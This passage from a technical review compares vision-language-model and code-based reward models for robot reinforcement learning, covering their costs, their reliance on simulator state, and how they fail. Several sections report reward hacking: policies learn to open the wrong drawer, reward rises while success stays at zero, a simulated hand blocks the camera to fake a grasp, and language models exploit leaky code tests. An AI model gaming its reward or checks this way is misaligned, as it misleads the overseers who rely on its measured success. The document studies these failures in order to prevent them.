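*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also found that a general VLM could outperform RoboReward 8B and Robometer at choosing the better attempt in 500 pairs from RoboRewardBench. However, small differences on RoboRewardBench mean little, because two measurements of the same model can differ by more than most of the gaps between leading models. *Robo2Process* (2026) measured an error of 0.996 for RoboReward 8B on the RoboArena videos, where Lee and colleagues had reported 0.768.

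### The cost of training and the delay of each judgement

Most of the demonstrations behind these models required people to operate robots, though laboratories had already recorded them for other purposes. RBM-1M takes up about 6 terabytes even after Liang and colleagues reduced the images to a low resolution and kept at most 32 frames per recording. The computation was modest by comparison. Robometer trained for about two days on four H200 chips, and anyone can now download the trained model. Moving these reward models to a better base model requires another round of fine-tuning, whereas D&A can switch to it at once.

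The cost in use is harder to avoid. RL-VLM-F consults its VLM occasionally and lets a small network score every step, but these methods need the large model itself for each new judgement:

| Judge | What it judges | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Reward Models, completion | One image | 0.34 s | Own graphics processor |
| Large Reward Models, progress | One image | 0.36 s | Own graphics processor |
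| Large Reward Models, comparison with written reasoning | Two images | 7.1 s | Own graphics processor |
| D&A with Gemini 3.1 Pro | A whole attempt | 23.7 s | $0.035 |
| D&A with Gemini 2.5 Pro | A whole attempt | 58.0 s | $0.060 |

CLIP takes about 5 milliseconds per image, some 70 times faster than the progress model. Wu, Yuan and colleagues partly offset the slower speed by computing a reward only every ten steps and reusing it in between. Their ManiSkill3 training took about 768,000 steps, so it needed 76,800 judgements. Run one after another, these would take nearly 8 hours with the progress model and more than 6 days with the comparison model. Computing a reward every five steps doubled the number of judgements without improving the policy.

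Delay matters less if the reward comes once per attempt. Lee and colleagues' 6,000 steps on the real arm amount to 86 full-length attempts. D&A would add 24 seconds to each, or about 34 minutes in total, and some of that could overlap with the time a person needs to close the drawer again.

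## What image-only experiments still took from the simulator

A pretrained reward model can work wherever someone can set up a camera, but most of the evidence for learning rewards from images comes from simulators, which can supply much more than images. In the MetaWorld tests of Wang and colleagues and Luu and colleagues, the policy read the simulator's state, so the claim to need no privileged state holds only for the reward. The two papers' appendices list several other kinds of help from the simulator.

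### The policy read the state

In all seven of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the policy's input came from the simulator's state. The MetaWorld policies received the usual 39 numbers, including the positions of the object and the goal. The rope policy received the coordinates of ten points along the rope and of the two grippers. The cloth policy received the positions of 64 points on the fabric, and the policy for the glass of water received seven numbers, including the amount of water outside the glass.

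Learning is easier from simulator state than from pixels. If a policy is given a handle's coordinates, for example, it only has to learn to reach the handle, not also to find it in the image.

After training, using simulator state in the policy is a bigger problem than using it in the reward, because a robot needs the policy's inputs at every action. RL-VLM-F's drawer reward never used coordinates, but its policy would need a source of them to open a drawer in a real kitchen.

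A real robot can estimate those coordinates. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) trained policies in simulation with several kinds of reward, then ran them on a real UR5 arm. They located the drawer, a dial and a hammer with ArUco markers, printed patterns whose position and orientation a camera can measure. For cloth and rope, they marked key points and found them by colour. With RL-VLM-F's reward, the drawer policy succeeded every time in simulation and in 65% of 20 attempts on the real arm. That drop reflects every difference between the simulator and the laboratory, including errors in the estimated positions.

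Neither Wang and colleagues nor Luu and colleagues trained a MetaWorld policy on pixels, so nobody knows how much their results depend on state. The closest evidence comes from *MVR*, which tested policies that received image features and the robot's own readings on ten MetaWorld tasks. Success averaged 35% with the benchmark's reward alone and 42% with an added reward from video. Both versions scored zero on four tasks, including a basic pushing task. Because both versions used the benchmark's reward, a poor visual reward cannot fully explain these failures.

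### The invisible arm and the starting position

Luu et al. and Ni et al. hid the simulated arm from the VLM, as Wang et al. had. This stops the gripper from covering the handle. Inpainting, the proposed substitute on real robots, is weaker because it can only estimate what is behind the arm, whereas a simulator can show it. If inpainting fills in the drawer incorrectly, the label could be wrong too.

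Hiding the arm also prevents the reward network from rewarding the approach, because its input image is the same whether the gripper is beside the handle or across the table. The agent gets no useful signal until it happens to move the drawer. Wang and colleagues started the gripper close to the object, which makes that first contact more likely, so this change probably matters more when the arm is invisible.

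A real arm can also start beside the drawer if someone knows roughly where the drawer is, and anyone can aim a camera at it. None of the three groups reports how its own method performs in MetaWorld with the arm visible. Wang and colleagues left the arm in the picture only for RoboCLIP, one of their baselines. Wang's and Ni's groups both changed the camera and the starting position, and neither reports a run of its own method without those changes. The closest measurement of the camera's effect comes from VLM-RM's kneeling humanoid, where a better view raised success from 91% to 100%.

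*Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how objects hidden from view affect a VLM's judgement. The researchers had Qwen2-VL-72B check at every step which parts of a task were complete. It was right less than 70% of the time on three of four simulated tasks, which they attribute to changing conditions such as occlusion. Their own system, T²-VLM, asks the VLM only at the start of an attempt, then tracks the objects from frame to frame, and was 83% to 95% accurate. The experiment does not separate errors caused by occlusion from the VLM's other errors.

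Erasing the arm could also harm a policy that uses the same camera. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested this with π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy that uses one camera on the scene and another on the wrist. π0.5 succeeded 18.7% of the time when the arm's links and the gripper's palm were missing from the scene camera's image, and 63.3% when it was also given the robot's readings of its own position. A reward and a policy that share a camera may therefore need different versions of each image.

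Wang and colleagues also left grasping out of the rope, cloth and water tasks. The cloth task starts with a corner already in the gripper, and the rope task with both ends held. The glass can move only along a line, so each action is a single number. A person could put the cloth in a real robot's gripper before every attempt, but that takes labour. A robot that has to pick up the cloth itself faces a harder task, and Wang and colleagues did not test how much harder it is.

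### Extra help in the simulated kitchens

In ALFRED, a simulated home, Luu and colleagues' agent saw through its own camera and received no object positions, but its memory held three human demonstrations of each task, 60 in all, before training began. Picking up a mug can take a dozen correct actions in a row, which random attempts would rarely produce. A real robot could have such recordings if someone steered it through the task. Luu and colleagues present ERL-VLM as eliminating the need for expert demonstrations, but in their experiments this is true only of MetaWorld.

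The agent chose among 5 movements and 7 interactions, and each interaction required one of 82 object types. This gives

5 + 7 × 82 = 579

possible actions. A mask removed the impossible ones, such as closing a tomato. A real robot could use a list of things that open and close, but it would also need a reliable grasping skill, because in ALFRED a single command picks up a mug.

The agent also received its pose, consisting of three coordinates and the tilt of its camera. The reward network took the same inputs as the policy, so the reward in these runs used more than images and a sentence. This is a small exception, because a mobile robot can estimate its own position and the pose contains no information about the mug. The pose could still affect the result if the network learned to reward a particular place in the kitchen.

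Luu and colleagues report no runs without the demonstrations, the mask or the pose. All the methods had the same help, so it cannot by itself explain why ratings beat comparisons in ALFRED. But we don't know how well ERL-VLM would do there without that help.

### Policies that also work from cameras

The broader claim does hold for ERL-VLM's real Sawyer arm, whose policy used only the camera picture and the gripper's readings. Luu and colleagues don't mention removing the arm from the pictures, so Gemini apparently judged them with the arm in view. However, that policy learned from recorded demonstrations, not by trial and error.

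More recent systems remove some of these requirements but usually keep or add others. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the MetaWorld policy took only pixels as input, and a VLM supplied a reward at the end of each attempt. The method, Demo2Reward, needs demonstrations, and both of its learning algorithms also used them to speed up training. The pretrained reward models that improved policies on real robots, including those of Lee and colleagues and of Wu, Yuan and colleagues, started with policies that had already learned from demonstrations. SOLE-R1 started from random policies instead. In Wu and colleagues' SPEAR, a real arm learned from scratch, but part of its reward came from a program that used measured distances.

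Other systems still need a success signal. *MARVL* (2026) gives the usual formula,

r = r_task + ρ · r_VLM

where r_task is typically 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and ρ sets the weight of the VLM's reward. VLM-PBRS, from Müller and Kudenko, also combines a VLM's judgements with a success reward. In a simulator, the success test usually reads the state, so privileged information can still enter through r_task even if the VLM sees only images.

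CoRe, Ni and colleagues' method, adds a reward program to a reward learned from a VLM's comparisons of short videos. The program needs a list of state variables instead of source code. CoRe also uses a picture of the completed task, and a success test to select the first program before training.

| Method and experiment | Source of the reward | Success test or benchmark reward | Demonstrations or goal images | Policy's input |
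|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, simulated robots | Source code and state values | Used to choose programs | None | State |
| Text2Reward, simulated arms | Expert's outline and state values | None, though a person may comment | None | State |
| LEARN-Opt, simulated robots | Description of variables and state values | None during the search | None | State |
| RL-VLM-F, all seven tasks | Images and a sentence | None | None | State |
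| ERL-VLM, MetaWorld | Images and a sentence | None | None | State |
| ERL-VLM, ALFRED | Images, actions, pose and a sentence | None | 3 demonstrations per task | Images, past actions, pose and a sentence |
| ERL-VLM, real arm | Images and a sentence | None | 50 demonstrations per task | Image and gripper readings |
| Demo2Reward, MetaWorld | Images and a sentence | None during policy training | Demonstrations | Images |
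| CoRe, simulated arms | List of variables, state values, images and a sentence | Used to choose the first program | Start and goal images | State |

Code as Reward also fits on the image side of this table, with expert recordings and the benchmark's success reward as its extra requirements.

### Code and images on the same tasks

Few studies have tested code-based and image-based rewards on the same tasks, partly because researchers tend to choose baselines with the same access as their own method, as Wang and colleagues did. In 2026, two groups compared both kinds. In Wu and colleagues' SPEAR experiments, the averages on six MetaWorld tasks were nearly equal, at 63.4% for Text2Reward and 65.1% for RL-VLM-F.

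In a broader comparison, Ni and colleagues tested two code-based methods and several image-based ones on ten tasks. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reward programs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied the comparisons and ratings. The figures are success rates for the first seven tasks and total episode rewards for the last three, averaged over three runs. Higher is better for both measures.

| Task | Eureka | Text2Reward | RL-VLM-F | ERL-VLM | Benchmark's dense reward |
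|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a football into a goal | 100% | 96.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% | 100% |
| Sweep a cube into a hole | 86.0% | 96.0% | 58.0% | 24.0% | 98.0% |
| Open a drawer | 100% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Press a button | 66.7% | 88.0% | 0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Turn a dial | 76.0% | 78.0% | 72.0% | 2.7% | 100% |
| Hammer a nail | 33.3% | 32.0% | 72.7% | 9.3% | 97.3% |
| Insert a peg | 66.7% | 33.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% | 100% |
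| **Average of these seven** | **75.5%** | **74.2%** | **56.8%** | **37.0%** | **99.3%** |
| Fold a cloth | −0.19 | −0.22 | −0.12 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Straighten a rope | 16.2 | 17.4 | 17.9 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Move a glass of water | −38.8 | −43.7 | −36.4 | −202.4 | −18.3 |

Code-based methods did better on average with rigid objects, while RL-VLM-F beat both of them on the cloth, rope and water tasks. This supports Wang and colleagues' argument that images help most with soft materials. ERL-VLM had this advantage only on the rope task.

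Eureka and Text2Reward had more access to the simulator than RL-VLM-F and ERL-VLM. Eureka received the environment's code, exact state values and a success test for choosing between reward programs. Text2Reward also used code and state, and Ni and colleagues gave it five rounds of written feedback. RL-VLM-F and ERL-VLM learned their rewards from images and a sentence describing the task, but the images had the robot arm hidden and the camera aimed at the object. The policies in all these experiments took the simulator state as input.

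Both methods ran at a smaller scale than in their original experiments. Eureka wrote 20 programs per task, compared with up to 400 in Ma and colleagues' experiments, and RL-VLM-F used 5,000 comparisons per MetaWorld task instead of 20,000. RL-VLM-F still cost more in model fees, at $0.79 per task compared with $0.03 for Eureka, and took longer, at 6.7 hours compared with 1.9. A single training run without reward generation took about an hour, so Eureka's time cannot include 20 full training runs one after another.

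Access to state did not ensure a good reward. On hammering, the benchmark's dense reward, which is also a program that reads state, reached 97.3%, while Eureka and Text2Reward stayed near a third. The state contained the necessary information, but GPT-4.1 mini did not find suitable terms and weights.

Ni and colleagues also tested the two halves of CoRe separately. This comparison is more even because the same VLM's preferences guided both halves, but their access still differed. The image half had pictures of the start and the goal, while the code half began with a program chosen by the success test. The code half averaged 83% on the seven MetaWorld tasks and the image half 59%. The image half did better on cloth, rope and water, most clearly on cloth (−0.14 against −0.32). Newer models helped the image half more on hammering, where Gemini 3 Flash raised its success from 49.3% to 62.6%,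 while GPT-5.4 raised the code half's only from 54.0% to 54.7%.

The cloth result also held on the real UR5. Corners were an average of 4.9 cm from their targets with RL-VLM-F's reward and 5.2 cm with ERL-VLM's, compared with 7.3 cm for Eureka and 7.0 cm for Text2Reward. On the drawer, the four methods succeeded in 65% to 80% of their 20 attempts each, too close to rank them.

Zhao and colleagues compared RL-VLM-F with Code as Reward, whose programs read pixels. Neither reward needed simulator state, but Code as Reward used five expert and five random recordings that RL-VLM-F did not. On four long tasks, such as stacking blocks in order, both did worse than T²-VLM, which did about as well as the benchmark's own reward. RL-VLM-F did poorly on two of the tasks and varied widely between runs on the other two.

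These studies also show why scores from separate papers are a poor guide. Two tasks appear in both the SPEAR and the CoRe experiments:

| Method and task | SPEAR experiments | CoRe experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward, drawer | 34.8% | 96.0% |
| Text2Reward, football | 8.9% | 96.7% |
| RL-VLM-F, drawer | 33.9% | 100% |
| RL-VLM-F, football | 75.4% | 80.0% |

Text2Reward's football score differs by 88 percentage points between the two papers, far more than most gaps between methods in either paper. The written feedback from Ni and colleagues may account for part of this. The two groups also used different VLMs for RL-VLM-F, and the VLM compared 40 pairs every 10,000 steps in the SPEAR experiments but every 4,000 steps in Wang and colleagues' work. Even the ranking of two methods can change. Luu and colleagues found that ratings worked better than comparisons for sweeping the cube, but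 Ni and colleagues, who ran the published code for both, got 24% with ratings and 58% with comparisons.

To measure the value of privileged state itself, researchers would have to train with the same reward program twice, once with exact coordinates and once with coordinates estimated from a camera. None of these comparisons did this.

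## How image-based rewards go wrong during training

A reward model can score recorded videos accurately and still give the wrong rewards to a policy trained on it. The recordings are fixed, but the policy changes its behaviour to earn more reward. It can earn more by completing the task or by producing images that the model scores too highly, and training reinforces both.

The risk is greatest when success is rare. Suppose a policy succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and a judge passes every success but also 5% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, the judge rewards all 10 successes and about 50 of the 990 failures. About five in six rewarded attempts are therefore failures, even though the judge is right 95% of the time. If those 50 failures have something in common, such as a gripper that hides the drawer handle, the policy can learn to repeat it. The judge's error rate then rises above 5%, because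 more attempts are of the kind it gets wrong.

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, more accurate reward models usually produced better policies, but a model with high average accuracy can still make serious errors on one kind of failure.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms with visual rewards. They used the simulator's state, which the reward models never received, to record what the arms did. In one task, the arm had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if it did not do this but pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm. In the other task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy.

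They tested four visual rewards:

- Robometer's estimate of the probability that the task is complete, based on eight frames
- Robometer's published training recipe, which rewards estimated progress, charges a small cost per step and ends the attempt once that probability exceeds 0.6
- RoboReward 8B's score from 1 to 5
- LIV's similarity score for the final image and the instruction

In the main experiments, PPO adjusted all 252 million parameters of a policy over 40 rounds of 126 attempts. A restricted version, the only one to include LIV, worked more like DSRL. It kept the policy fixed and learned only which of 24 noise sequences the policy should turn into movements.

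The starting policy for the drawer succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The main experiments changed these rates as follows, in percentage points:

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success rose with every reward, so someone watching only the success rate would have missed the fault. It also carried over to a real Franka arm. In 120 trials per reward, the arm opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure.

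Testing Robometer's accuracy beforehand would not have revealed the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure by the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to chance. Most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise, which kept the average high. Robometer seems to recognise the type of task but not which drawer the instruction names. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

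### What predicted the failure

Fine-tuning often maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Under this objective, the best policy produces each attempt with a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting policy) × exp(r / β)

where r is the attempt's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of the attempts it can replace. It does not have to score higher than success.

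The drawer task shows how this works. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that every attempt scores the average for its type:

| Outcome | Share before | exp(r / β) | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 3.39 | 23% |
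| Other failure | 68.7% | 1.43 | 47% |

After training, the measured shares were about 27% for success and 25% for the wrong drawer. Both increased as the share of low-scoring failures fell.

Luo and colleagues tested the rule on stacking before they trained any policy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so it mainly stacked the decoy in place of the target, and the rule compared those two outcomes. In one arrangement of the cubes, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average reward of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, and training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, the rule predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. The rule was right in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

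Stronger optimisation can also reduce success. In two runs of the restricted version, training concentrated on the noise sequences with the highest Robometer scores. These mostly led to the wrong drawer, and the success rate fell.

Checking a reward with this rule takes 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, while one training run takes 5,040. But someone has to sort those attempts by outcome, either by using simulator state or by watching the videos.

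The repair needs no labels, but it depends even more on the simulator, because the image-based reward now requires privileged state and control over rendering. After each attempt, the system copies the simulator's state, returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, and renders the images again for Robometer to score. Opening the upper drawer therefore earns no credit. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure.

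### Rising reward, zero success

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* describes a training run in which the reward rose but the agent never completed the task. The task, from MetaWorld, was to put a nut on a peg. At every step, Qwen3-VL 8B used images of the attempt so far to judge whether the task was complete, and each "yes" earned a reward.

The VLM's errors on clips from demonstrations help explain why. According to *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, the VLM approved 5.3% of clips showing an unfinished task but only 0.6% of clips showing a finished one. At those rates, an agent would get more reward by stopping short of the peg than by completing the task.

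*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of language models whose reward comes from automatic tests of their code, cites a theoretical model in which wrong behaviour spreads if the checker passes failures more often than successes. If the checker passes successes more often, the wrong behaviour dies out. The nut judge passed failures more often. A checker can also do this for just one kind of failure. In the restricted drawer experiments, Robometer's test for ending an attempt passed 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-drawer failures.

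Demo2Reward, the method introduced in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, tries to fix the judge by rewriting its instruction. It starts with three demonstrations in simulation, or ten on a real robot, with a label at each step for whether the task is complete. Cutting a demonstration off after each step turns 100 steps into 100 labelled clips. A second VLM sees the current instruction, its error rates and some misjudged clips, and proposes a new instruction. The system keeps the new version if it raises this score:

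share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips recognised

The small weight makes avoiding false approvals the priority. It also favors instructions that reject everything, which score exactly 1. The original nut instruction scored 0.947. The best new one was useful but scored 1.0015, only 0.0015 more than rejecting everything. Searches that reached the reject-everything solution rarely recovered, so the researchers ran ten per task.

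The original instruction asked the robot to pick up a nut and place it onto a peg. The new one described the nut as a grey circular object and required it to be fully seated on the red peg, with no visible gap. The researchers also tuned the instructions for other tasks:

| Task | Unfinished clips approved, before → after | Finished clips recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
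| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

These rates come from the same clips that guided the tuning, all cut from successful demonstrations, so the performance of the trained policies is better evidence. On four MetaWorld tasks, including the nut, Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40%, although the policies in these runs received one reward at the end of each attempt instead of one per step. On a real robot arm learning to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to training with a hand-defined success test.

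The square-nut policy also improved, although far fewer successes were recognised with the new instruction. This fits the finding of *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) that false approvals harm learning more than missed successes do. The paper suggests giving a reward only once per attempt, and only when the similarity score passes a high threshold, so that an agent cannot keep collecting reward by staying in a wrongly approved position.

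Some of the tuned instructions may depend on the simulator. For example, the instruction for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot to be visible near the spout. The dot is apparently MetaWorld's goal marker, and a real kitchen would not have one.

RoboReward also failed as a reward in these experiments, despite its high accuracy on real-robot videos. The researchers tried its scores unchanged, rescaled, and reduced to success or failure, but no version led to consistent success on the two MetaWorld tasks they tested. They suspect that its training on real videos transferred poorly to the simulator.

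### Misjudged videos and stricter thresholds

Lee and colleagues published three videos that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored incorrectly. In one, the gripper slumped to the right of a drawer handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave it only 2. In the last, the robot held a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down, and the model gave it 5.

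They then asked the model to describe each video. It identified the objects correctly but got the decisive events wrong. For the closed drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle and a pull that never happened. For the open one, its description stopped when the gripper was about to grasp the handle. The model may be filling in a typical sequence of events from a few clear images, which would make it especially likely to misjudge failures that start like successes.

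One remedy is to accept only confident judgements. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, improved a robot policy partly with imagined attempts, videos generated by a model that predicts the results of the robot's actions. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 4B selected the successful ones for the policy to imitate. Its direct yes-or-no answers were too generous, so they accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They checked both rules against human labels for 40 attempts:

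| Rule | Successes accepted, of 22 | Failures accepted, of 18 | Share of accepted attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 | 8 | 35% |
| Probability above 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 17% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 25 correct judgements to 26. The attempts the model accepted were much more likely to have actually succeeded, but it now rejected a third of the successes it had previously accepted.

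The threshold works here because more than half of the 40 attempts were successes. If the policy succeeded 1% of the time and the error rates stayed the same, about 96% of accepted attempts would still be failures, so a threshold is better suited to improving a working policy than to training one from scratch. Guo and colleagues do not report training a policy without the threshold, so its effect on the final success rate is unknown.

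### What an image cannot show

The wrong-drawer failures were errors of judgement that a better model could correct, because the images showed which drawer was open. But if two situations produce the same image, any reward computed from that image alone must be the same for both. If 30% of attempts that end with a certain image succeed, even a perfect judge can only assign that image a 30% chance of success.

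Depth is a common source of error. From one camera, a gripper 10 cm in front of a handle can look much like one that is touching it. People have the same difficulty. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot, trained on human judgements, that placed its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers added lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

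The example of the monkey held above the towel may involve both kinds of error. Lee and colleagues say in one passage that the monkey is obviously hovering, but in another they describe the final image as ambiguous. A camera at table height would probably settle the question.

Benchmarks can hide the problem of missing information. Lee and colleagues told the model that checked the artificial failures in their dataset to reject any video in which key details were not visible. This helps keep the labels correct, but it removes many of the cases in which no judge could succeed.

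Several remedies supply the missing information, and most of them require more access:

| Missing from the image | Remedy | What someone must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Objects behind the gripper | Another camera | A second view of the scene |
| Distance from the camera | Another camera or a depth camera | A second view or depth measurements |
| Earlier steps | The whole video | A recording of the attempt and more computation |
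| Contact force | A force or touch sensor | Sensor readings, or exact forces from a simulator |

Adding a second camera to a real robot is fairly easy, but force is harder to measure from images. Even more cameras would not reliably show the difference between a gentle scratch and the 3,000-newton push in the simulated care task.

Video keeps the reward purely visual, but adding images does not always help, because the judge needs to see the right moments and be able to use them. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether software agents have completed tasks on a computer. On tasks longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed attempts that the judges marked as successful rose from 20% to 37%, because the last five screenshots were not enough to confirm that the whole task was complete. In another test, increasing the number of final screenshots from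 1 to 16 brought no steady improvement. In robot experiments, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* reports worse policies when the VLM was given the full video than when it was given five evenly spaced frames.

Demonstrations can show what counts as finishing the task, as in Demo2Reward, but they cannot reveal what the camera misses during a new attempt. They also bring back the need for a person or scripted controller that can already do the task, and for someone or something to label when it is complete.

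### Exact state can still give the wrong reward

A reward program with access to the simulator's state can read exactly which drawer is open, but it can still reward the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues tried a simpler fix for the drawer task, which set the reward to zero whenever an object not named in the instruction moved. The rule used exact positions but still failed, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers and lost their reward too.

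Text2Reward's drawer program also rewards the wrong thing, a closed drawer at rest. Anyone who reads the program can find this before training and add the missing condition:

```
rest = 1.0 if drawer_still and opening >= target else 0.0
```

A neural network has no such line to read or edit. RoboReward 8B has about eight billion parameters, and no label shows which of them make it confuse drawers. To find the error, Luo and colleagues had to set up a scene with a second drawer that could open and count wrong-drawer failures separately. Correcting the model would probably take more training, for which they recommend examples of the robot performing the right action on the wrong object.

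Reading a program can also miss errors. The rule about unnamed objects looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know how a successful arm moves. Running a program on recorded successes and failures would catch many such errors, and the same test works for a network.

Even a reward made entirely of readable code, such as a set of automatic tests for computer programs, can be hard to get right. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the original tests accepted some wrong answers, which inflated the measured reward by 8.37 percentage points compared with a stricter set. Three unrelated language models already gave the same characteristic wrong answers before any training, and the original tests rewarded those answers. Similarly, the drawer policy opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts before Robometer scored any of its training. In both cases, looking at the untrained model's mistakes could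 have exposed the faulty reward.
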